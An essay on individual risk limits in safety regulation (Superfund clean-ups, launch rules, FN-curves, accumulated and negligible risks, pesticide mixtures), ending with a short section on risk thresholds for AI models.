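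The philosopher John Broome argues in *Equity in Risk Bearing* (1982) that Keeney's conclusion about gambling is a mistake, because the kind of utility function Keeney used is incompatible with valuing fairness. A planner who judges results only by the number of deaths considers one death equally bad whether she picked the victim or drew lots. Suppose that one of two workers has to do a job that will certainly kill whoever does it. Tossing a coin gives each a 50% risk, which seems fairer than choosing one of them, but exactly one still dies. A planner can therefore prefer the coin toss without wanting to gamble with the number of deaths.

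The coin toss raises a problem for anyone who values equal risks for their own sake. However the coin lands, one worker lives and one dies, which is no better than if the planner had chosen who would die. Under a principle called State Dominance, one option can't be better than another if its outcome is no better in any possible situation. The coin toss is then no improvement, unless its fairness counts as part of the outcome. Stefánsson rejects State Dominance because he thinks it prevents planners from properly respecting people's preferences. Someone who accepts the principle and looks only at who lives and dies can still support a risk limit, but only because of its effects on how people's lives turn out.

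Broome's own theory of fairness doesn't lead to a maximum either. For people with equally strong claims, *Treating Broome Fairly* sums up the theory as "Treat equal claims equally". If everyone in a town has a 1 in 100 risk of death, they are all treated equally, even though the risk is terrible. But a household with a tiny risk of 2 in a million may have a complaint if everyone else's is 1 in a million.

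Broome also allows other considerations to outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that when a rescuer can save either one person or five, tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that she should save the five without tossing one. In the waste example, choosing Y over X spreads the risk more fairly but leads to about 36 more deaths over 40 years. On Broome's view, a regulator would have to weigh the fairness against those deaths, and a fixed limit doesn't let her do that.

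### Safety before money

Some legal scholars defend stricter protection through tort law, which determines when people must compensate those they injure. Gregory Keating argues that death or a crippling injury can end a person's ability to pursue any of her aims, while the cost of prevention usually falls on a business that can spread it among many customers. He would therefore require precautions against significant risks of such injuries even when they cost more than they are worth in a cost-benefit analysis. Under a feasibility standard, a business must keep adding precautions until more would threaten its survival.

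A feasibility standard can leave a high risk in place, as OSHA's benzene rule did, because the remaining risk depends on technology and on what the industry can afford. A safety standard does set a maximum risk, but the regulator first has to decide what counts as safe.

Mark Geistfeld argued in a 2001 article that cost-benefit analysis can be reconciled with the principle that safety matters more than money. He would give a potential victim's interest in safety more weight than the financial interests of the person who endangers her. In the waste example, the filters in option Z prevent expected deaths valued at about $1.28 million a year. If safety counted three times as much as money, the regulator would require the filters if they cost up to about $3.8 million a year, but would still allow option X if they cost more.

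Neither version helps much in choosing between X and Y, which have the same financial cost. Some people's safety is at stake whichever option is chosen, so the principle that safety matters more than money gives no reason to accept the extra deaths.

Adler gives another reason to treat very high risks differently. Cost-benefit analysis values a harm by how much people would need to be paid to accept it, but someone who knew that a policy would kill her might refuse any sum. Economists avoid this problem by pricing small risks instead of certain deaths. If the payment a person would demand rises without limit as death becomes certain, it must at some point rise faster than the risk. This supports giving extra weight to someone with a 90% chance of dying. The argument probably matters little when a regulator is choosing between a maximum annual risk of 2 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 10,000, since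 people trade risks that small against money in everyday life.

### A limit that officials can enforce

A limit has practical advantages that don't depend on any theory of rights or fairness. A company can find out in advance what it must achieve, and neighbours can complain about a breach without showing that their safety is worth more than the company's products. In *Energy Supply, Risk and Justice*, Ash attributes opposition to nuclear power mainly to a lack of trust, and argues that people trust regulators who treat them justly. He also notes that investors are reluctant to finance new power stations if they can't predict the safety standards, and that regulators lack the resources to repeat every safety calculation a company makes.

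A limit also protects against inflated claims about benefits. Suppose a factory produces $5 million in benefits and causes $8 million in harm each year. If its owner convinces the regulator that the benefits are $10 million, the factory passes a cost-benefit test. The exaggeration doesn't help under a limit that excludes benefits. This protection can matter even when the regulator itself makes the claim about benefits, as EPA did in the ethylene oxide case when it appealed to patients' lives without quantifying the benefit.

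But a limit gives companies more reason to dispute the risk estimate, which may be even easier to manipulate. For benzene and ethylene oxide, the choice of potency figure can decide whether a plant complies, and counting deaths can't settle which figure is right. Ash cites research from 1969 which found that people tolerate risks they choose at about a thousand times the level of risks imposed on them. Applied to the British limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, that ratio would make the tolerable level for an imposed risk 1 in a million, which he describes as close to unverifiable.

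For pollution, a regulator can deal with much of this problem by turning the risk limit into a limit on exposure. If it adopts a unit risk of 5 in a million for benzene, the middle of EPA's range, a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes a concentration of 20 µg/m³. Under EPA's range, the lifetime risk at that concentration could be anywhere from 44 to 156 in a million, but inspectors can measure the benzene, and a company can't escape the limit by hiring a scientist who argues for a lower unit risk. The practical case therefore supports a fixed number even though scientists can't determine exactly which number is right, as long as the regulator chooses a reasonable one and applies it to everyone.

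This works less well for rare accidents, because there is nothing comparable to measure. Inspectors can check the thickness of a tank's walls or the distance to the nearest house, but not whether the tank will rupture once in 100,000 years. The analysts may also have overlooked something. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson argues that for people who aren't experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk. If analysts calculate an annual risk of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that they are wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000. The plant would meet a limit of 1 in a million on paper, but its neighbours would have good reason to believe their risk was ten times that.

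Officials who want to discourage manipulation also have a reason to refuse exceptions, because each one encourages the next applicant to ask for another. That reason is strongest when a company asks to exceed the limit because of benefits that only it can estimate. It is much weaker in the choice between X and Y, where the benefits are the same and the argument for an exception is that it would prevent 0.9 expected deaths a year.

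## What a limit costs and lets through as the exposed population changes

An individual risk limit sets the same ceiling whether a hazard threatens ten people or a whole country. This was one of Adler's main objections to American practice in *Against "Individual Risk"*, where he argued that regulators should use population risk or another measure that grows with the number of people exposed. A limit can lead to enormous spending that prevents almost no deaths when few people are exposed, and can allow hundreds of deaths a year when many are.

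### Clean-ups that protect very few people

Under Superfund, EPA decides whether a site needs a clean-up largely from the risk to one highly exposed person, without counting how many such people there are. In *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1997) estimated the number of cancers expected over 30 years at 150 sites where EPA had chosen a clean-up in 1991 or 1992, and compared it with the cost of the clean-up. They based their estimates on EPA's measurements of the chemicals at each site and data on how far the contamination had spread, who used the groundwater and how many people lived nearby.

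EPA calculated that the individual risk was at least 1 in 10,000 at 126 of the 145 sites with any expected cancers, but only ten sites would cause one or more cancers in 30 years. At the median site, the clean-up would prevent 0.017 cancers, the number expected if 17 people each have a risk of 1 in 1,000.

The clean-ups cost $2.2 billion and would prevent 731 cancers, or about $3 million per cancer prevented. That average is misleading because 652 of the cancers were at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. The median cost was $384 million per cancer. Sites where prevention cost less than $5 million per cancer accounted for about 704 of the cancers and $76 million of the spending. Sites where it cost more than $100 million per cancer accounted for about five cancers and nearly $1.5 billion.

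At the median cost, removing a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one person takes $384,000. Removing it from a family of three takes about $1.15 million, far more than the price of most American houses, so paying the family to move would often have been cheaper.

Someone who thinks that each neighbour has a right to protection might accept even this price. But at many sites EPA was protecting hypothetical residents, because it assumed that someone would build houses wherever that was feasible. Viscusi and Hamilton quote the judge Stephen Breyer on a dump in New Hampshire, a swamp where no children played. It was already clean enough for children to eat a little of its soil on 70 days a year. The last stage of the clean-up would have cost $9.3 million and raised this to 245 days.

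When Viscusi and Hamilton left out future residents, the number of sites with a risk of at least 1 in 10,000 fell from 126 to 86. That saved $420 million and prevented only three fewer cancers. An individual's claim to safety can't justify much of that $420 million, because a house that is never built has no residents to hold such a claim. A legal restriction on building would protect potential residents just as well.

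EPA's other cautious assumptions also raise its risk estimates. It assumed an adult drinks two litres of contaminated water a day for 30 years, whereas the averages were 1.4 litres and nine years. These two choices alone make the calculated risk nearly five times as high. Viscusi and Hamilton recalculated the highest risk from swallowing soil or water at 67 sites, using average values for intake, duration and concentration. The share of sites with a risk above 1 in 10,000 fell from 94% to 54%.

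The median of $384 million per cancer is based on EPA's cautious figures. It rises to $6.4 billion with average concentrations, a ten-year delay before cancers appear, and a 3% discount rate.

The limit didn't cause all of this spending. In 1986 Congress told EPA to prefer permanent treatment to cheaper measures such as containing the waste or restricting access. Resources' *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* describes a study of 110 sites that found EPA balanced costs against benefits as far as the law allowed. A programme with the same risk limit and a free choice of remedies would have cost less, though nobody knows how much less. At 87 of the 101 sites where cleanup cost more than $100 million per cancer prevented, none of the remedies EPA had considered would have brought the cost below that figure.

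### What else a clean-up might be worth

One reply to these figures is that a cautious estimate may be about right for people who are unusually sensitive or who face several hazards at once. EPA's method did not account for how different chemicals act together. Viscusi and Hamilton report that minority residents living within a mile of a Superfund site had an average of 11.4 polluting facilities or sites around them, compared with 6.3 for white residents.

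This is a good reason to protect the sensitive neighbours, but it can't close the gap between costs and benefits. If a tenth of the population is five times as sensitive as EPA assumed and the rest are as sensitive as it assumed, the expected number of cancers rises by 40%. That number would have to be 77 times as high to bring the median cost down to $5 million per cancer, the value Viscusi and Hamilton took from studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.

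Clean-ups also prevent harms other than cancer. In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate*, Probst objects that Hamilton and Viscusi compare the whole cost of a clean-up with only the cancers it prevents. At mining sites, which are among the most expensive, the main danger is often damage to the nervous system from lead. Viscusi and Hamilton did count 113,000 people living within a mile of a site who were exposed to some chemical above its threshold for non-cancer harm. EPA could have protected more than 100,000 of them by cleaning up only the sites where preventing a cancer cost less than $100 million. But they counted skin rashes and brain damage alike, so the count doesn't answer Probst's point about lead.

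House prices might capture some of the missing benefits. Gamper-Rabindran, Mastromonaco and Timmins found in *Valuing the Benefits of Superfund Site Remediation* that the median house value in a census tract rose by 15.4% after EPA removed a site from the Superfund list. The average clean-up in Viscusi and Hamilton's sample cost about $15 million, so the same percentage gain on 1,000 houses worth $100,000 each would cover the cost.

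The evidence on house prices is disputed. Duke University's *The Benefits of Cleaning Superfund Sites* explains that an earlier analysis by Greenstone and Gallagher could have missed local gains because it used the median price in each tract. A tract can be several kilometres across, while the contamination may affect only the nearest streets. If the gains are real, many clean-ups are better value than the cancer figures suggest. The number of people exposed would still matter, because the total gain depends on the number of houses.

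The people who live near these sites are often poor, which is another reason to spend more on clean-up than cost-benefit analysis would justify. Gamper-Rabindran and colleagues found that the cheaper houses in a tract were more likely to be close to the waste, and that their prices rose most after a clean-up.

But counting people might help disadvantaged communities more than an individual limit does. Minorities made up 17% of the population around the average site in Viscusi and Hamilton's sample, but 32% to 39% around the expensive clean-ups that cost less than $5 million per cancer prevented. An agency that put those sites first would send money to places with more minority residents. The evidence is thin, since only about five sites met the $5 million cut-off, and the difference was smaller at a cut-off of $100 million.

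### Small risks to a whole country

A product that gave each of 330 million Americans a one-in-a-million annual risk of death would kill about 330 people a year, even though that risk is the strictest of HSE's general benchmarks.

At $14.2 million per death, that is a loss of $4.7 billion a year. If a safer design would prevent all the deaths and cost each person $5 a year, or $1.65 billion in total, a cost-benefit analysis would strongly favour it, but a limit of one in a million would not require it. Britain's ALARP duty might, though HSE doesn't usually press for further reductions at that level of risk.

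Nobody can say who the 330 will be, but it is practically certain that some people will die. If the deaths are independent, the chance that nobody dies in a given year is about 1 in 10<sup>143</sup>. It may seem worse to approve a product that is certain to kill someone than one that merely might.

However, that certainty depends on how the regulator groups people. If 1,000 districts of 330,000 people each decided separately whether to allow the product, each district would probably have no deaths that year, with a 72% chance of none. The country would still have about 330 deaths a year. Having the districts approve the product one by one therefore can't remove whatever is wrong with approving it nationally.

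The certainty that some users will die does not give any one person a stronger complaint either. Suppose the product is worth $20 a year to each user, who would accept the risk for $14.20. She gains on balance, and having 330 million others in the same position does not make her worse off. This fits Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's view that people have no rights as a group beyond their individual rights. If a complaint instead depends on what actually happens, each of the 330 people who die has a complaint no stronger than that of the only person killed by a hazard that threatened just 100 people and was unlikely to kill any of them.

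The number of deaths does change with the population. A theory that considers only individual complaints, one at a time, has trouble explaining why 330 deaths are worse than one. The reply to Adler that relies on separate individual claims can explain why a regulator should protect 17 people at high risk, but it needs some other principle to explain why the regulator should also care about the 330 deaths.

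### Curves for accidents that kill many people

Regulators who use individual limits often add a second limit that depends on the number of people harmed. For industrial accidents, they commonly draw an FN-curve, which shows how often an installation might have an accident that kills N or more people. To draw one, analysts list the possible accidents with their frequencies and death tolls, and then add up the frequencies starting from the deadliest accident. A hypothetical plant might have these three:

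| Accident | Deaths | Annual chance of this accident | Annual chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Explosion | 60 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 |
| Fire | 5 | 20 in 10,000 | 22.5 in 10,000 |

Under HSE's criterion, the annual chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people must not exceed 1 in 5,000, or 2 in 10,000. The toxic cloud and the explosion would each meet this alone, but their combined chance is 2.5 in 10,000, so the plant fails. If 20,000 people live nearby and share the risk equally, each has an annual risk of about 2 in a million. This is a fiftieth of HSE's individual limit for the public, so the plant would pass if it were judged by that limit alone.

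HSE's criterion sets the permitted frequency for only one death toll, so a regulator has to decide how quickly the frequency should fall from there as the toll rises. If it falls in proportion, the limit for an accident with 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year. If it falls with the square of the death toll, as in the old Dutch guideline, the limit is 1 in 500,000 a year. The Dutch guideline was also stricter for 50 deaths, at 1 in 2.5 million a year. That was 500 times as strict as the British criterion, though the guideline was not binding.

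HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The criterion also doesn't limit deaths that happen one at a time. The product that kills 330 Americans a year would meet any limit on accidents with 50 or more deaths, because it never kills 50 people at once.

### Two limits on every rocket launch

American rules for rocket launches directly limit the total risk to the public as well as the risk to each person. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* limits the expected number of casualties among the whole public, counting serious injuries as well as deaths, to 0.0001 per launch. It also limits each member of the public's chance of becoming a casualty to one in a million. People in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch sites have separate limits.

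If n people all face the same risk r, a rule with an individual limit L and a collective limit T requires

r ≤ L and r ≤ T ÷ n

For launches, T is 100 times L. The individual limit is therefore the stricter one when fewer than 100 people are exposed, and the collective limit is stricter when there are more. Three hypothetical launches show the effect:

| | Over a ranch | Over a town | Over a city |
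|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Risk to each | 5 in a million | 5 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| Expected casualties | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Within the individual limit? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Within the collective limit? | Yes | Yes | No |

Without the collective limit, the operator could fly over the city, where the expected casualties are 20 times as high as over the ranch. Without the individual limit, it could put the ranchers at a thousand times the risk of anyone in the town, for the same expected number of casualties.

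Adding a second limit doesn't solve the Superfund problem, because it can only rule out more options. It can't loosen the first limit when few people are exposed. The launch over the ranch remains illegal even though it would take about 20,000 such launches to cause one casualty. A regulator could exempt cases with a very small expected total, much as EPA did with the coke plants, but then the ranchers would no longer have a guaranteed maximum risk.

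Both limits can still allow a small chance of a disaster. Suppose a rocket has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing into a stadium with 50,000 spectators, where it would cause 50 casualties. The expected number of casualties is 0.5 in 10,000 and each spectator's risk is one in a billion, so the flight meets both limits. A third rule covers such cases by leaving out the probability of failure. If a foreseeable failure would be expected to cause more than 0.001 casualties once it happened, the operator must be able to abort the flight or have shown that the vehicle is reliable enough.

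SpARC450, a committee that advised the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on its launch rules, called this calculation virtually impossible for vehicles returning from orbit. In November 2026 the FAA proposed that, for vehicles that fall from orbit without control, operators could instead show that the vehicle would break up enough to make a single event with several casualties unlikely (Jspace News, *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules*, 2026).

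The individual limit has proved more stable than the collective one. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced separate collective limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The agency also rounds the collective risk to one significant figure, so a launch with a risk of 149 in a million can pass. It made the changes partly to avoid granting so many waivers. It did not change the individual limit, because very few past launches had exceeded it. XCOR, a rocket company, commented that it is easier to reduce the risk to one person than to the public as a whole.

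How strict a collective limit is also depends on whom the regulator counts. SpARC450 complained that the FAA had started to include people on ships outside the launch area without raising the limit, which in effect made it stricter. In December 2026 the Transportation Department proposed leaving launch companies' own staff out of one assessment of harm from debris, according to *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs* (Novelly, 2026). That could make compliance easier without changing any numerical limit.

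A limit on the total has the same weakness as an individual limit if it applies to each launch separately. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommended the two launch limits partly because they should lead to no expected public casualties for many years. The United States had 217 commercial launches in 2025. If every one had been exactly at the collective limit, we would expect one casualty every 46 years. The government wants 10,000 launches a year by 2035, and at the same limit we would expect one casualty a year.

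The FAA suggested to SpARC450 that the whole industry could share an annual risk budget, but the committee did not agree on any approach. With 10,000 launches, keeping the expected total at its 2025 level would require a per-launch limit about 46 times as strict. SpARC450 instead asked the FAA to consider looser limits.

The FAA used to let no more than 6,412 aircraft a year fly through the outer parts of the zones where debris might fall (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*). This cap gave the agency 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years, or a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. In June 2026 the FAA removed the cap, but it still keeps aircraft out of the most dangerous parts of the zones. If ten times as many aircraft now fly through the outer parts at the same risk per flight, the chance of a fatal accident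 within 80 years rises from 5% to 40%.

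## Many small risks to the same person

A limit on each launch or factory doesn't limit the total risk to a person exposed to many of them. Suppose a regulator lets no source add more than 1 in 10,000 to anyone's annual risk of death, and a town has a hundred sources that each add 1 in 100,000 to a resident's risk. Each source is at a tenth of the limit, but together they add about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. If one company owned all hundred and the regulator counted them as a single source, the regulator would have to refuse permission.

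### Permitted separately, forbidden together

Two sources are enough to cause the problem. If a company wants to build two furnaces that would each add 6 in 100,000 to a neighbour's risk, a limit of 1 in 10,000 permits either furnace alone but forbids both, because together they would add 12 in 100,000.

Absolute moral rules raise a similar problem. A ban on punishing the innocent might hold however large the benefits of punishment, but a court can never be certain that a defendant is guilty. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) considers three ways to apply such a rule. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, courts can't punish anyone. If only certainty of innocence rules it out, the rule almost never applies. The remaining option is to punish only when the chance of innocence is below a threshold, which works like an individual risk limit.

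Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that a threshold leads to paradoxes. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes their example of two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. He may kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but never someone who endangers them innocently, and he can't tell whether the skiers know about the danger. If the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, as in the earlier detention puzzle, he may shoot either one but apparently not both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would be 7.8%.

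Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effect of the other. A bomb disposal expert might defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires but set it off by cutting both. The furnaces aren't excluded, because each adds the same risk whether or not the company builds the other.

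### Whose risks to add up

Aboodi and colleagues hold that each person can object only to his own risk. This view avoids the paradox because neither skier can object on the other's behalf. A regulator who sets one rule for a whole industry can give the same answer when the risks fall on different people.

Huemer objects that a limit on each person's risk makes it too easy to justify harming people at random. Suppose nobody may face more than a 10% risk of having their rights violated. A soldier can end a war, and save far more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can destroy one of ten cities, each with a million civilians, that a computer picks at random. Each civilian in those cities faces a risk of exactly 10%, so the limit forbids shooting the man but permits destroying a city. A regulator can avoid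 this result by adding a limit on total casualties, as the American launch rules do.

The answer also doesn't help when both risks fall on the same person. The furnaces' neighbour has a total risk of 12 in 100,000, and she can object to that on her own behalf. Huemer thinks such cases are rarer than those involving different people, which is true of criminal trials, since few people are tried repeatedly. For pollution they are normal, because someone who lives beside an industrial estate breathes the fumes from all its plants every day. The regulator permitted all of those plants, so it can't tell her, as each plant's owner can, that it has added very little to her risk.

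Another reply is to count the risk from the first act when judging the second, so that the company may build either furnace but not both. Huemer rejects this for criminal justice. If courts had to count one another's possible mistakes, they would need stronger proof with every trial, until they could convict almost nobody. If jurors counted only their own, someone who had already convicted a defendant who had a 4% chance of being innocent might need 99% certainty in the next trial, while a new juror needed 95%. Tarsney likewise finds it implausible that one person may take a risk and another may not just because the second has used up more of her lifetime "moral risk budget".

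These objections are much weaker if each person at risk has their own budget. The regulator then adds up only the risks to that person, so the total doesn't grow with the size of the country, and a company's record elsewhere doesn't matter. A company can still complain that it has to stay out because others came first, but that is a dispute about how to share the budget.

Tarsney's own solution is to judge each choice separately and give a combination of choices no moral status beyond that of its parts. Both furnaces could then go ahead. This is awkward for a regulator who makes one rule for a hundred plants, because it isn't obvious whether the rule is one choice or a hundred. Tarsney counts choices by what a person can control independently. A marksman who could shoot the skiers one at a time makes two choices, even if he kills both with a single bullet. If he can only shoot both or neither,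 he makes one choice, and the 7.8% counts against him. Tarsney admits that this is counterintuitive. By the same reasoning, the resident's protection would depend on the agency's legal powers. An agency that could license each plant separately could let the resident's risk reach 1 in 1,000, but one that could only permit or ban the whole industry could not.

Huemer would give up the threshold and weigh each risk in proportion to its probability, so that a large enough benefit could outweigh it. *Moral priorities under risk* replies that theories with strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. But proportional weights remove the problem, because two equal risks count twice as much as one, whether the regulator considers them together or separately. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has this advantage, so an official can price the harm from a new furnace without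 knowing what other pollutants the neighbour breathes.

A regulator who gives extra weight to high risks has to assess a person's risks together, even without a limit. Under the steep welfare function described earlier, with an exponent of 6, one furnace costs about $890 a year and two cost about $6,790. The second furnace therefore adds more than six times the cost of the first, and an official who priced each one alone would miss most of the harm.

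### Risks small enough to ignore

A cut-off for negligible risks can make accumulation worse, because officials don't add up risks that they ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that such cut-offs have no place in rational decision-making. They first point out that no single figure suits every population. In an imaginary population of 10<sup>20</sup>, even a 1 in a trillion risk to each person would kill about 100 million people.

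The cut-off therefore has to depend on how many people the risk affects, and the regulator has to decide which group to consider. If each district decides alone, every district may call a risk negligible even though somebody in the country will almost certainly die from it. If the regulator considers the whole population over time, an official assessing a new chemical has to predict which other chemicals people will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson make this argument about populations, but it also applies to one person. Officials can assess each chemical alone and miss the person's total risk, or they can try to predict everything she will be exposed to during her life.

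Lundgren and Stefánsson have a second argument against ignoring small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. An official who ignores that risk has no reason to prefer the safer paint, even though it is clearly better.

The best argument for a cut-off is that it saves officials' time. Adler points out that an analyst has to ignore something, since there are infinitely many possible models of how a dose causes harm. But he finds that nobody has worked out which cut-offs save enough effort to justify the mistakes they cause. A cut-off might also cause few mistakes. Lundgren and Stefánsson cite Mumpower's point that if tiny risks cost enough more to eliminate than larger ones, ignoring them can lead to the same decisions as a full cost-benefit analysis. Stefánsson and Lundgren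 (2022) report in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that Aven and Seif defend the principle as useful in practice.

A regulator can handle the playground paint case by using the cut-off only to decide when to stop looking for improvements, while still choosing the safer option when it costs no more. HSE's lower benchmark allows this because the duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies to risks below one in a million.

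Accumulation is harder to deal with. The regulator needs an upper bound on how many sources can reach one person, but it doesn't have to predict every exposure. If there are at most 20 sources, and it ignores each one that adds less than one in a million, the risks it ignores add up to less than 20 in a million. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* uses similar reasoning to explain that proposed cut-offs for radiation are usually higher than those for food additives because there are far fewer sources of radiation.

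According to the same chapter, a single chemical that reaches people through air, water and food is unlikely to be much of a problem, because one or two routes usually account for most of the exposure. The chapter describes the number of chemicals as a greater concern. If drinking water contained 300 chemicals that each carried a cancer risk of 1 in 10 million a year, the total risk would be 30 in a million a year, or about 2 in 1,000 over a lifetime.

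### A budget for each person

In radiation protection, the public dose limit of 1 mSv a year applies to a person's total dose from all sources, and the recommended maximum for any one source is 0.3 mSv. Three sources at that maximum would give someone 0.9 mSv, which is within the limit, but a fourth would bring the total to 1.2 mSv. Where more than three large sources overlap, the regulator therefore has to add up the doses, because the maximum for each source is no longer enough to keep the total within the limit.

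For workers, someone has to keep a record of each person's exposure across employers. If a welder has already received 18 mSv of radiation this year, the British limit of 20 mSv allows him only 2 more, wherever he works. The plants can hire other welders, but he may lose part of his income because of a rule meant to protect him.

When factories share a neighbour's budget, the regulator has to decide which of them gives way. Suppose the limit is 100 in a million a year, and plants A and B already add 50 and 40. Plant C wants to open and add 20, which would bring the total to 110. Cutting the risk by one in a million costs A $500,000 a year, B $100,000 and C $300,000. The regulator could share the budget in several ways:

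| | Risk from A | Risk from B | Risk from C | Annual cost of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer gives way | 50 | 40 | 10 | $3 million |
| Everyone cuts by the same percentage | 45.5 | 36.4 | 18.2 | $3.2 million |
| Whoever can cut most cheaply gives way | 50 | 30 | 20 | $1 million |

The neighbour is equally safe in each case. Requiring the newcomer to make the cut leaves existing permits unchanged, but it encourages companies to claim a large share early. With equal percentage cuts, no company can rely on its permit. The cheapest solution makes B pay for C's arrival, but C could pay B between $1 million and $3 million in compensation, and both would be better off than if C made the cut. The regulator would have to check such a deal house by house, because B and C may affect different neighbours.

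### Limits for a whole site

A regulator can avoid some of this by setting one limit for everything a site releases. Suppose a plant emits five carcinogens that each add 40 in a million to the nearest neighbour's lifetime risk. It meets a limit of 100 in a million for each chemical, but together they add 200 in a million, so the same limit for the whole site would require the owner to halve the total. The owner can decide which process to change, and usually knows better than the regulator which change would be cheapest.

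To apply a site limit, the regulator needs a full list of the site's emissions and a model of where each one goes. Adding up the highest risk from each chemical could overstate any one person's total risk, because the highest concentrations may occur at different houses. A site limit also doesn't cap the combined risk from separate sites, so under the Dutch rules someone who lives between two sites can legally face almost twice the limit.

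When EPA wrote its 1989 benzene rule, one commenter wanted it to count background pollution and every source of a pollutant, so that nobody's total risk exceeded 1 in 10,000. EPA agreed to consider these where it was "practical and reasonable". It refused to routinely assess exposures to several chemicals, because that would be very difficult and possibly impractical.

A few commenters preferred a ceiling of 1 in 1 million because people are exposed to many carcinogens at once. A ceiling that low roughly limits a person's total risk, since it would take a hundred sources at the ceiling to give someone a risk of 1 in 10,000. The regulator doesn't need to know what other sources are nearby, but a plant with no other source for miles has to meet the same ceiling as one in a crowded industrial area.

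### Adding up chemicals

Food regulators have gone further in adding up exposures from different companies' products. *Beyond Compliance* points out that a food can meet the legal limit for every residue and still contain several that affect the same organ. These residues may be harmful together even if each is below the dose at which it would cause harm alone.

*Cumulative risk assessment methodology applied to non-dietary exposures* describes the usual steps for pesticides. Experts group the substances that cause similar harm, find a dose of each that has no observed effect, and estimate people's combined exposure. They then calculate a margin of exposure, which is the no-effect dose divided by the dose a person receives. For three substances with margins M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub> and M<sub>3</sub>, the combined margin is

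1 ÷ (1/M<sub>1</sub> + 1/M<sub>2</sub> + 1/M<sub>3</sub>)

If three pesticides have margins of 250, 300 and 200, their combined margin is 81. A regulator who requires a margin of at least 100 would accept each pesticide alone but not all three together.

The formula assumes that doses of similar chemicals add up. According to *Risk Assessment of Chemical Mixtures in Foods*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), EPA and international food safety bodies make this assumption by default. But chemicals can also strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

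The calculation also requires data on which chemicals the same person is exposed to. *Aggregate Consumer Exposure and Risk Assessment in the EU* warns that assuming everyone receives the maximum from every source would greatly exaggerate the total. If 5% of people have a high exposure to each of three products, and the exposures are independent, only 1 person in 8,000 has a high exposure to all three. But the exposures may not be independent, since someone who eats a lot of one fruit may eat a lot of others.

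EFSA has tried the method on pesticides that affect the nervous system and the thyroid. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures* reports that combined exposure stayed within safety limits for all age groups. But *Scientific and Regulatory Perspectives on Chemical Risk Assessment of Pesticides* finds that EFSA's groupings remain largely non-binding and that regulators apply them inconsistently. One reason is the lack of data on combined exposure.

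If a group of pesticides exceeds its budget, the assessment doesn't determine which ones to restrict. In the example with three pesticides, the regulator could bring the combined margin above 100 either by halving exposure to the third or by banning the second. Farmers may need one of these two pesticides far more than the other, so the regulator has to compare costs and benefits to choose, even if it ignored them when it set the required margin.

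## Limiting the risk an AI model's behaviour imposes on one person

Hundreds of millions of people use AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of them every day. Even a tiny risk of death for each user can add up to many deaths, and small risks in single conversations can accumulate for someone who has thousands of conversations. Governments and developers have begun to set thresholds for the harm these models might cause, but the main ones are meant to prevent disasters and don't cap the risk to any one person.

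### Thresholds for large-scale harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold concerns the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely that harm may be. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

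They think risk thresholds are better in principle because they concern harm itself. But nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Companies mostly use capability thresholds already. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes its own policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

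Koessler and colleagues mention that other industries set separate limits on individual and societal risk. They count harm to users among the effects a threshold for AI could cover, but don't propose a limit on individual risk for AI.

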